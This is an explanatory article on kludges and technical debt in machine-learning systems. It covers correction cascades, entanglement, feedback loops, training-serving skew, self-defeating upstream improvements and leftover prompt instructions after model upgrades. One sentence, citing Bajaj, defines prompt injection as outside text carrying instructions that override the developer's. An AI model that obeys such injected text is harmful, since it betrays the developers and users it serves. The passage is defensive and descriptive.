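# Kludges in machine-learning engineering and their effect on system reliability

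## What a kludge is and how a learning system is built

A kludge, or workaround, is an improvised fix that stops a symptom without removing its cause. If a number in a program keeps coming out doubled, for example, a kludge would be to add a later line that divides it by two instead of fixing the calculation that doubles it. Engineers have used the word since the 1940s, at first for electronics and later for software. Machine-learning systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from data, are prone to kludges because the cause of a fault is often hard to find and remove. People who run these systems have a practical interest in how much kludges harm reliability and whether building a system from separate, replaceable parts would help.

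In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that its language models were mentioning goblins and gremlins far more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal, a score that a model is trained to increase. OpenAI had designed this signal to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. So for Codex, its coding agent, the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins and gremlins to the developer prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each request. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the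 instruction also rules out raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the creatures mentioned, which suggests that the tendency is still in the model.

The reward signal in this story contained a bug, a fault that nobody intended. The prompt line is a kludge because someone wrote it on purpose and it left the fault in place. Technical debt is the future maintenance and failure that a team might face because it chose a quick solution now. Here, somebody at OpenAI has to remember why the line exists, check that it does not interfere when a user is programming a fantasy game, and delete it once a later model no longer needs it. A kludge that disappears with the next release may add hardly any debt, while a team that never writes tests can build up heavy debt without using a kludge.

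### Where the debt metaphor comes from

Ward Cunningham coined the debt metaphor while working on software for managing portfolios of short-term securities. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) wrote that shipping first-time code is like going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, time spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest, which in the worst case can stop an entire engineering organisation.

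A slide deck by Schwarz opens with the transcript of a 2009 video in which Cunningham describes a team that keeps adding features without reorganising the program to reflect what it has since learned about them. Eventually, he says, the program contains no understanding and all the effort goes on interest. His debt metaphor describes this failure to reorganise, not sloppy work. It fits kludges fairly well, since engineers often write them before they understand the fault.

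Some technical debt is worth taking on. The chapter *Technical Debt* in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) borrows the software writer Martin Fowler's distinctions between deliberate and inadvertent debt and between prudent and reckless debt. For example, a company that makes delivery robots for pavements may copy each new obstacle-detection model onto the robots by hand, knowing that it will eventually have to automate the job, because a working prototype brings in investors and customers. That debt is deliberate and quite possibly prudent. Skipping the safety tests on the same model is reckless, since the company could lose its licence to operate after an accident. By this standard the goblin line looks prudent, because the harm was small and fixing the underlying cause had to wait for a later model. In practice, according to the chapter, much debt is inadvertent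 and reckless, because people did not know better or had no time.

### From raw data to an answer

A machine-learning model is a function whose internal numbers, called weights, come from data instead of from a programmer. The pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a trained model and uses the model to produce answers for users. *Automating the ML Pipeline*, another chapter of Kästner's book, illustrates a pipeline with a property website that shows an estimated value for every home.

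The site first has to collect data. Estate agents type in the details of new listings. A supplier sells the site records of past sales, compiled from public notices. The site's own logs show which homes and photographs visitors look at. For training, each example also needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give. For a past sale, the label is the sale price. For homes that have not sold, experts may supply an estimate.

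Engineers next prepare the features, the measured properties that the model receives as input, such as floor area or number of bedrooms. Their code removes implausible records, fills gaps (for example, by using a local formula to calculate a missing tax figure) and puts the numbers on a common scale. Some features are the output of another model. The site might use one model to rate a home's state of repair from photographs, then pass the rating to the model that estimates the price.

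Then the model is ready for training. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum of the features $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the estimated price and the $w$'s are the weights. Training searches for the weights that minimize the sum, over all past sales, of the squared differences between estimated and known prices, $(y - \hat{y})^2$. A large language model has billions of weights and produces text, but it is trained in a similar way, through many small adjustments to the weights that reduce a measured error or raise a reward. With a standard library, two lines of code are enough to train a simple model.

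Before release, engineers evaluate the model on labelled homes withheld from training. Serving means running the model where the website can send it a home's details and get an estimate back. Careful teams give a new version to a small share of users first and keep the old one ready. Monitoring software then keeps checking the estimates, and it can alert someone or start a new round of training if those for one region drift away from actual sale prices.

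Each step is upstream of the steps that use its output, and those steps are downstream of it. The photograph model is upstream of the price model, and the web page is downstream of both. A component is a module if engineers can change or replace it without touching the rest. Its interface, the stated form of its inputs and outputs, makes this possible. A trained model looks like a module because it takes in a home's details and returns one number. *Automating the ML Pipeline* recommends building the stages as modules too, but warns that they interact even when their interfaces are stable, which engineers call entanglement. For example, a change in how the team cleans the data often calls for different features and training settings.

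Many teams now skip most of the training by taking a large language model that someone else has built and adapting it with prompts or a little further training. They still have to collect examples, evaluate, serve and monitor the model, and connect all of these parts.

### Glue code and the five per cent

Glue code connects the parts of a learning system. It carries data from one component to the next, converts formats and works around the peculiarities of packages that other people wrote. It owes much of its notoriety to a group of Google engineers, Sculley, Holt and colleagues, who first wrote about it in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014). The longer version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), became the founding text of the subject.

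"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" argues that teams can develop and deploy a learning system quickly and cheaply, then find it difficult and expensive to maintain. Such a system has all the maintenance problems of ordinary software plus a set of its own. These additional problems affect the system as a whole because its behavior depends partly on data, so a programmer can tidy every file without fixing them. The paper's examples include correction cascades, in which each model corrects the one before, and configuration settings that nobody reviews. The paper also agrees with Cunningham that "not all debt is bad, but all debt needs to be serviced."

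All of this is based on experience inside Google. The paper does not sample systems or report any counts, and it states that there is no strict metric for tracking technical debt over time. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that the list predates systems built on large language models and so omits problems such as prompt injection, where outside text carries instructions that override the developer's. Bajaj still finds the original patterns relevant to the newer systems.

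The paper's best-known figure is that a mature system might end up as at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. This is an estimate by Sculley and colleagues as practitioners, not a measurement. They used it to support a narrow argument, that writing a clean solution of one's own can cost less than wrapping code around a general-purpose package. Others have since repeated the figure without the argument. *Introduction to Machine Learning Production Systems*, a chapter of an O'Reilly handbook for practitioners, puts the model at about 5% of the code that an application needs in production.

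*A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,928 open-source Python projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and some popularity on the hosting site GitHub. The study counted a function as related to machine learning if it called a machine-learning library, created a model or formed part of one. Even by this wide definition, which includes functions that merely load a finished model, the projects consisted mainly of traditional source code. This supports the view that most of the code in a learning system does something other than learning, but it does not confirm Google's estimate of 5%, because a public project on GitHub need not serve customers around the clock and not all of its traditional code is glue.

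### Correct behaviour that nobody can write down

Programmers check ordinary code against a specification, a statement of which outputs are correct. A sorting routine must return the items it received, in ascending order, and anyone can verify that it did. No such specification exists for the value of a house. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic without relying on data. The website uses machine learning because no one can write down the rule for pricing homes.

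When a house-price model values a home at 412,000 and it sells for 430,000, that one case does not show whether anything is broken. Engineers can judge the model only by its average error on homes outside its training data, and an average can easily hide a fault that affects a few streets. The interface does not help much either, because it specifies that the output is a number but not what that number should be.

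### Outages and silent failures

A silent failure makes a system's output worse without causing an error message or a crash, unlike an outage, which people notice quickly because the system stops answering. Suppose the supplier of sales records switches from square metres to square feet. A flat of 100 square metres is now recorded as 1,076. The website stays up and every program accepts the value because it is a valid number, but the model multiplies it by a weight learned from square metres, so the estimate is far too high.

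An engineer who sees the absurd prices might add a rule, applied after the data arrive, that divides any area above 700 by 10.76. Most prices then look reasonable. But a studio of 46 square metres, entered as 495 square feet, falls below the threshold and is listed as 495 square metres. A mansion of 800 square metres, entered in metres, is reduced to 74. The proper repair is upstream, where the site could record the unit with each number and convert it once.

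Faults of this kind also occur in the underlying software. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined 1,168 reported issues with Keras and TensorFlow, two widely used model-building libraries, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs that affected users' programs. The true share could well be higher, because people seldom report bugs they haven't noticed. Tools cannot easily find the unreported bugs either. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal test can reliably catch every silent bug, because their symptoms vary so much.

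Testing the model alone would miss most of them. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, examined the 27 silent bugs in two published collections. No such tool could have caught 21 of them, mostly because they were in the surrounding code: the training loop, the data pipeline, the library, or the software that spreads training over many machines. One program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, which on the property site would have matched homes with other homes' prices. The sample is small, but it fits the Google engineers' view that the trouble would be in the surrounding code.

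Evidence is more limited for systems already in use. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The incidents came from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems. Brief outages rarely lead to court cases, so the percentage probably overstates how common silent failures are among all failures.

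### Reliability and robustness

Both sorts of failure reduce reliability, which is how consistently a deployed system does its job. An outage harms its availability, and a silent failure harms the quality of its output. Robustness is how well the system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction, using definitions from an international standard. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining the level of performance under a variety of circumstances.

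A kludge can make a system more reliable under current conditions but less reliable when those conditions change. The rule that divides large areas by 10.76 makes the estimates more reliable as long as the supplier sends square feet and the homes on the site are medium-sized. If the supplier goes back to square metres, the original code would work again unchanged, but the patched code will wrongly divide the area of every mansion on the site by 10.76.

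## Corrections that tie models together

The floor-area patch and the fault it corrects now have to change together, although they belong to different organisations. Learned models depend on one another in much the same way, even without a patch, because training fits each model to its inputs as they are at the time.

Sculley and colleagues sum up this entanglement in the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one feature shift, training may change the weights of all the others. Adding or removing a feature can do the same, and so can changing the learning settings, sampling method or training data.

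Suppose the property website has two measurements of each floor area, one from the estate agent and one from a public register. Their errors are unrelated and average out to zero. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error uses the weights

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the average squared errors of the agent and the register. If both are equally accurate, each gets a weight of 0.5. Then the agents buy laser measures, which cut their squared error to a quarter. The next round of training gives the agents a weight of 0.8 and the register 0.2. Nobody touched the register, yet the model now relies on it much less.

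Engineers can try to avoid entanglement by training models separately and averaging their outputs, which is called an ensemble. Sculley and colleagues suggest this for problems that divide naturally, but warn that ensembles often rely on their members making unrelated errors. If two price models have unrelated errors and each has an average squared error of 1, their average has a squared error of 0.5. Suppose one team then improves its model to 0.8, but the new version makes nearly the same mistakes as the other model (a correlation of 0.9). The squared error of the average rises to about 0.85, and even the best weighting only lowers it to 0.80.

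### Correction cascades

A correction cascade starts when a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. The quick solution is a small model that adjusts the first model's output. Another team then adjusts that result for its own case, and so on. Handwritten rules can form a cascade too.

Suppose the website's photograph model rates every house's state of repair 10 points too high on a 100-point scale. The team that runs the price model cannot change the photograph model, so it subtracts 10 from each rating. A house that should score 60 gets 70 from the model and 60 after the patch. Months later, the photograph team fixes the fault. Its model now outputs 60, and the patch reduces this to 50. Every house is now rated 10 points too low, although the photograph team's own tests show only an improvement.

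Suppose the original model overrated flats by only 4 points. Subtracting 10 left them 6 points too low, so a third team, which looks after the pages for flats, added 6 points back. With both patches in place and the original fault unrepaired, every rating is correct. The table shows the error that each possible change would cause.

| Change | Error for houses | Error for flats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
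| Repair the photograph model | −10 | −4 |
| Stop subtracting 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Stop adding 6 to flats | 0 | −6 |
| Repair the model and stop subtracting 10 | 0 | +6 |
| Repair the model and stop adding 6 | −10 | −10 |
| Remove both patches, leave the model | +10 | +4 |
| Repair the model and remove both patches | 0 | 0 |

Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". A team that tests its own change on the whole system sees the ratings get worse and reasonably withdraws it. Two teams acting together cannot break the deadlock either, because all three have to release their changes at once. Every further patch doubles the number of combinations.

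The paper offers two ways to avoid the deadlock. Engineers can give the original model the features it needs to tell the cases apart, here whether a home is a house or a flat, so that it learns the corrections itself. Or they can accept the extra work of building a separate model for the new problem. Retraining would also help if the patches were small trained models, since they would learn to make no correction once none was needed. But somebody has to know that those models exist and need retraining.

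### Undeclared consumers

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Engineers usually create one because it is convenient. For example, the photograph model writes its ratings to a log, and a marketing engineer working to a deadline uses them to set up a weekly email featuring every home rated above 70. When the photograph team repairs its model, every home whose correct rating is between 61 and 70 drops out of the email. No program reports an error, and the photograph team could not have tested for the effect because it did not know the email existed.

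Sculley and colleagues note that this hidden coupling can make any change to a model difficult, even an improvement. They recommend restricting access to outputs or requiring a service-level agreement with each consumer, because engineers under pressure will otherwise use the most convenient signal. A team that knows its system depends on another model's signal can keep a frozen copy of that signal until it has checked the new version. The copy may go stale, though, and someone has to maintain several versions at once.

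### Feedback loops

A model in use can also influence the data on which it will later train. Suppose sellers on the property website look at its estimate before they set an asking price, and that homes end up selling for a price halfway between their true value and the estimate. Each year the site retrains on these sales, and a fault in the pipeline adds 10,000 to every estimate. If $e_t$ is the error in year $t$, then

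$$e_{t+1} = 0.5\,e_t + 10{,}000$$

The error is 10,000 in the first year, 15,000 in the second and 17,500 in the third, then approaches 20,000. The monitoring software compares the estimates with sale prices, which have moved halfway towards the estimates, so it reports only half of the error. An engineer who subtracts the reported 10,000 will at first leave the other half.

This is a direct feedback loop. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to what the system does or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. The website could hide its estimate for a random sample of homes and measure its error on those. In theory the right tools are bandit algorithms, which try uncertain options to learn from them, but they don't necessarily scale to the number of options in a real product.

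In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. One system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. An improvement to the product system changes where people click, and the review system learns from those clicks. The two systems may belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's stock-market model can change the firm's bids, which changes the market data that a rival's model uses. The rival's engineers could not find the cause by searching their own code.

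### When retraining is not enough

In the deadlock example, the harm comes from patches that nobody updated. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked in *Fixes That Fail* whether an upstream improvement can do harm even after engineers have updated everything downstream. They call an improvement to an upstream model self-defeating if that model does better on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its own test than before the change, even after engineers have retrained all the downstream models with the same learning algorithms. The test data and error measures stay fixed throughout.

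To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into parts. Let $R$ be the expected loss of the downstream model after training, and $R^*$ the lowest loss that any system could reach on the same task. Between them are two other values. $R_v$ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach using the output of the upstream model $v$. $R_{v,H}$ is the lowest loss that the team's chosen type of downstream model could reach using that output. Then

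$$R - R^* = \underbrace{(R_v - R^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{(R_{v,H} - R_v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{(R - R_{v,H})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

If the downstream model gets worse, at least one of these parts must have grown.

Upstream error grows when the new output is less useful for the downstream task, no matter which downstream model the team uses. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that separates cats from dogs. An update could improve it by giving all dogs nearly the same internal representation, but a downstream model that uses this representation to tell breeds apart would then have little information about breed.

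Approximation error comes from the limits of the chosen type of model. In one example, the upstream model predicts each example's position on a plane, and the downstream model has to separate two classes with a straight line. A line separates the old, inaccurate positions reasonably well. Improving the upstream model makes the positions more accurate, but the true boundary between the classes is then less straight, so the retrained line makes more mistakes. A more flexible downstream model could have benefited from the improvement.

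Estimation error arises because training does not find the best model of the chosen type, often for lack of data. Wu and colleagues give the example of a downstream model that can draw quadratic curves and has six labelled examples. After the upstream improvement, a quadratic curve can still separate the classes well, but its shape is more complicated and six examples are too few to find it. More labelled examples might solve the problem.

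When two upstream models feed a third, the upstream error also includes compatibility error, the loss that occurs because one upstream model is not the best possible match for the other. Suppose the website estimates a home's value by adding the outputs of two models, one for the building and one for the land. For one home, the building is worth 250,000 and the land 150,000. The building model wrongly includes 20,000 of the land's value and the land model omits the same 20,000, so the total of 400,000 is correct. Replacing the building model with a perfect one, which outputs 250,000, lowers the total to 380,000, because the unchanged land model still omits 20,000. Retraining the final step cannot recover the missing amount if it varies from home to home and no other input reveals it.

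Compatibility also suffers if an update makes one model's predictions the same as the other's, because the downstream model then loses information that only the old version supplied. Wu and colleagues concede that their examples of compatibility error may seem contrived, but they point to online advertising as a likely real case. One model predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement, and another predicts whether the person will buy the product. Their predictions may well be correlated, since a purchase can only follow a click.

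### Better disparity estimates and worse car detection

The same paper tests the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use, with data from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. The system takes a pair of images from cameras mounted side by side. An upstream model estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula converts the disparities into distances and produces a 3D point cloud. Two downstream models use the images and the point cloud, one to detect cars and the other pedestrians.

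Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the disparity model. The baseline learned to minimize errors in distance and had an average disparity error of 1.28 on the test data. The replacement learned to minimize errors in disparity and reduced this to 1.21. The researchers then trained new detectors for each version, using two existing designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table shows average precision for three-dimensional detection, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

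| Detector | With baseline disparity model | With improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on those within 20 metres | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on those within 20 metres | 44.10 | 46.14 |

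Both car detectors got slightly worse. For pedestrians, Point-RCNN lost almost seven points, while Frustum PointNet stayed level on the same measure but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when scored on a bird's-eye view.

Wu and colleagues attribute the loss in car detection to upstream error. Distance $z$ and disparity $d$ are related by $z = C/d$, where $C$ is a constant of the cameras. A small disparity error $\Delta d$ therefore causes a distance error of roughly

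$$|\Delta z| \approx \frac{z^2}{C}\,|\Delta d|$$

The same disparity error produces 16 times as much distance error at 40 metres as at 10. The baseline was trained on distance, so its training penalised disparity errors more heavily for faraway points, while the replacement's training did not. Within 20 metres the replacement had a lower disparity error than the baseline (1.21 against 1.32), but beyond that its error was higher, at about 1.2 against 1.1, and most of the cars were relatively far away.

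This explanation cannot account for the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. The likely cause is approximation or estimation error. The detectors trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the new model made the point clouds of distant ones noisier, which made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the improved disparity model helped both detectors, but Point-RCNN's new score of 34.20 was still slightly below the 34.42 it had reached with the old disparity model and all the training data.

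The experiment covers one dataset and one upstream change, and the tables give a single score for each combination. The one-point drop in car detection could be partly chance, although it appears in both designs and both views. The large drop for pedestrians is less likely to be chance. The replacement was better only in disparity error, which is a poor measure here because driving depends on distances, but a team that supplies a disparity model to many others may well judge it by that error.

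### Joint training and calibrated outputs

If engineers train the upstream and downstream models together, training also adjusts the disparity model's weights to reduce the detector's errors. This could repair the loss in car detection, because the disparity model would learn to estimate distant points more accurately. But joint training needs access to both models, which a team does not have if a cloud provider owns one of them. It is also impractical if the models use incompatible software, or if one needs retraining every few hours and the other is very expensive to train. Some components, such as decision trees, do not allow the necessary calculation. An upstream model with hundreds of dependents also has to meet conflicting requirements. In the KITTI system, the car detector needs accuracy at long range, while the score on the pedestrian test depends on accuracy at short range.

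Wu and colleagues also suggest constraining what a model can output, for example through calibration, though they did not test this. A classifier is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. If every version is calibrated, a downstream rule such as "send an alert above 80%" keeps roughly the same meaning after an update. Calibrating the photograph model against expert ratings would have removed its 10-point error at the source. But calibration cannot restore information the upstream model has discarded. For example, a model can give perfectly calibrated probabilities for cats and dogs even if its output doesn't distinguish between breeds of dog.

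The paper leaves open whether making an upstream model fairer can make downstream models less fair. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) partly answers this using a mathematical model of one developer fine-tuning (training further) another's model. The downstream model may not inherit a constraint that the upstream developer imposed, and may even reverse it. The constraint still forces the downstream developer to give up more performance to meet their own requirements.

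### Upgrading the model underneath

A team that builds on another company's language model does not control when that model changes. It can usually pin a version, meaning it keeps requesting the same one, but only until the provider retires that version. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers do so within 12 to 18 months of general release and do not always announce changes to the models they host. Ordinary libraries can cause similar trouble. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) reports that changes to the default settings of Scikit-Learn, a popular machine-learning library, can shift a model's accuracy by up to 77 percentage points without raising an error.

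In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured the effect of upgrading a model without changing its prompt. The models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. Under one prompt, UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly. Under another, EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and the grade is derived from those ratings. On search data from 2019, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.80% to 35.63% under UMBRELA but raised it from 38.95% to 45.06% under EXAM.

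Averages also don't show how many individual answers change. Yu and colleagues report a 28.0% regression from this upgrade under UMBRELA and describe it as a share of the older model's correct judgements. Agreement fell too far for that to be right, so the figure is almost certainly a share of all judgements, which would mean the upgrade lost about half of the older model's correct answers. Smaller updates did much less damage. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced a regression of 2.3%. Going back to an older model isn't safe either. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression of 6.7%, and reversing that upgrade produced one of 21.8%.

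In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a way to predict such losses. They studied five updates to small open models. Each update raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points but also broke some answers that had been right. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested warning signs such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' probabilities, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test with 164 programming problems. In the others, the old model's own mistakes cancelled most or all of the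 benefit.

Prompts can form correction cascades too. An instruction that compensates for a weakness in one model becomes an overcorrection when the provider fixes that weakness in the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes a case at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in language model. Older models had needed Cursor's instruction to gather information thoroughly and use additional tools as needed. GPT-5 was thorough without it, and on small tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly for things it already knew. After Cursor softened the wording, GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search.

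Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had similar experiences. Its *Prompting best practices* warns that instructions written to make older models use their tools more may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too much. For Claude Opus 5, it recommends deleting instructions to double-check work, because the model already does so and the extra checks waste time. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* adds that instruction files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower output quality.

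A leftover correction may also add expense without any benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once. Anthropic's engineers changed the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, to clear the text and restart the model with handover notes. Anthropic found these resets essential for that model, although they made the system slower, more complicated and more expensive to run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the problem had disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight".

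Such remnants can pile up. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of the standing prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the deleted rules had been deliberate trade-offs. One told the model to write almost no comments in code because older models often wrote incorrect ones, even though some users wanted comments and some complex code needed them. The evaluations may not cover the rare accidents, such as deleted files, that led Anthropic to write strict rules.

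## Faults carried by data, configuration and old code

A leftover instruction is easy to find in a prompt, which is a single text. Faults in data preparation are harder to find because the steps are usually spread over many scripts, queries and files, which different people wrote at different times.

### Pipeline jungles

Sculley and colleagues call this kind of tangle a pipeline jungle. It grows as a team adds data sources one at a time. The property website might start with a single table of past sales. Then someone writes a script that copies school ratings from a public web page, and a query that matches them to homes by postcode. The combined table has too many flats, so a colleague adds a step that discards half of them and saves the result to a new file. Each addition is reasonable and takes only an afternoon. Two years later, nobody is sure which steps the price model still needs,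 or what would happen if the school page changed its layout.

Testing each step separately does not solve this. *Data Processing Pipelines*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, describes a pipeline in which one stage adds a field for a later stage, which does not expect the field and drops it. Both stages finish without an error, but the data never reaches the user. Engineers can catch such faults only by running the whole pipeline, which is expensive. Sculley and colleagues think a team can avoid a jungle only by planning data collection and feature preparation as a whole. In their view, scrapping an existing jungle takes a lot of work but can be worthwhile. They suspect that jungles often arise because researchers and engineers work too separately.

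Data dependencies are also harder to trace than code dependencies. If a programmer deletes a function that another file uses, a compiler or linker can report the broken reference before the program runs. Few teams have a comparable tool for data. If a script reads the tenth column of a table and someone inserts a column before it, the script will still read the tenth column, which is now the wrong one. Sculley and colleagues mention one exception, a system in which engineers label every data source and feature so that software can trace the dependencies.

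### Inputs that change and inputs nobody needs

An input is unstable if its behaviour changes over time. The photograph ratings were one example, since another team could retrain the model that produced them. A lookup table calculated from data can also change without anyone editing it. Suppose the price model gives each word in a listing a value based on its rarity, $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of listings and $n$ is the number that contain the word. If 100 of 10,000 listings mention a heat pump, the value is 4.6. If 2,000 do a few years later, the value falls to 1.6. Until someone retrains the model, mentioning a heat pump adds only about a third as much to the estimate as before.

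Some inputs hardly improve a model but can still break it. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that replaces its product numbers and, to ease the transition, gives the model both the old and the new ones. New products have only a new number, but the model continues to rely on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products go wrong.

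Such features get into a model in several ways. Some were useful until a newer feature made them redundant. Engineers under deadline pressure may test a group of features together and keep them all, including the useless ones, or accept a new data source for a tiny gain in accuracy. A model may also rely on a feature that is only correlated with the real cause, which works until the correlation breaks down.

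To find unnecessary features, Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly removing each one in turn and measuring the effect. This test can mislead when two features carry similar information. The property website has two measurements of floor area, from the agent and the public register, and removing either one would have little effect because the other remains. A team that deleted both on this evidence would leave the model with no measurement of floor area.

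### One missing value, two codes

Training-serving skew is a difference between what a model receives or computes in training and what it receives or computes in use. Suppose an online shop uses the number of days since a customer's last purchase to predict whether they will buy something in the next month. New customers have no last purchase, but the model needs a number. The engineer who prepares the training data enters 999. Another engineer, who writes the live service, leaves the value blank, and the software converts the blank to 0.

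Let the trained model calculate a score from the number of days $d$ and turn it into a probability with the logistic function:

$$s = 1 - 0.05\,d, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

| Customer | Days in training | Probability | Days in live service | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought today | 0 | 73% | 0 | 73% |
| Bought 20 days ago | 20 | 50% | 20 | 50% |
| Bought 60 days ago | 60 | 12% | 60 | 12% |
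| Never bought | 999 | almost 0 | 0 | 73% |

For a new customer, the score should be −48.95, which gives a probability of almost zero. The live service calculates a score of 1 and a probability of 73% because it uses 0 for the days since the last purchase, as if the customer had bought something that day. No program reports an error, because 0 is a valid number of days. The shop's tests on withheld customers also show no problem, because those records come from the training pipeline and contain 999 instead.

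The value 999 is itself a kludge, because it fills a gap in the table without recording that anything is missing. An engineer who discovers the fault may add a second kludge, a rule in the live service that changes every 0 to 999. This corrects the predictions for new customers, but the prediction for someone who bought something this morning drops from 73% to almost zero. A proper repair would add a separate feature for whether the customer has ever bought anything, and use the same code to calculate it in training and in the live service.

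### Data faults in working systems

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of how data faults develop. In 2020, the researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers gave the name "data cascade" to a chain of events in which a data problem causes growing harm downstream. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

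The most common cause of data cascades was the messiness of the physical world, which affected 54.7% of interviewees. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed on images with specks of dust. Developers' lack of expertise in the field where the model would work affected 43.4% of interviewees, and organisations' poor documentation of their data affected 20.8%. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

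The 92% is a share of the people interviewed, not of systems. Interviewees described their own experience, and the researchers found some of them through personal contacts. Many of the faults, such as dust on a lens, had nothing to do with kludges. But the study suggests that data problems were a normal part of this work and that people often noticed them late.

More recently, companies have measured training-serving skew in their own products. *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes a model that ranks restaurant advertisements at the delivery company DoorDash. The model was judged by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With more than 40 new features, it scored 2.1% above the existing model's baseline in offline tests on stored data, but 1.8% below that baseline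 on live traffic.

To check whether customers had changed their behaviour since the training data was collected, the team took the same live requests, rebuilt the new features as it had for training and ran the model again. The improvement returned, at 2.05%, so the problem was in the features. The training data was built as if the live model would have yesterday's values, but most values were two or three days old. The database that supplied the live features also never deleted old entries, so it kept returning values that were blank in the training data. For one feature, these leftover values made up 45.6% of those the live model received.

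The team then rebuilt the training data with older values, choosing the delay that best matched live performance. This cut the gap between offline and live AUC from 4.3% to 0.76%. It is a kludge, although a well-understood one, because the live data are as stale as before and the model has been trained to match them. If another team speeds up the data, the mismatch could return. Song and colleagues call it a short-term solution and note that it does nothing about the leftovers. Their long-term solution is to record the features that the live model receives and train on those, but this slows development. They also note that DoorDash's earlier tree-based models were less sensitive to such differences because decision trees group values into ranges.

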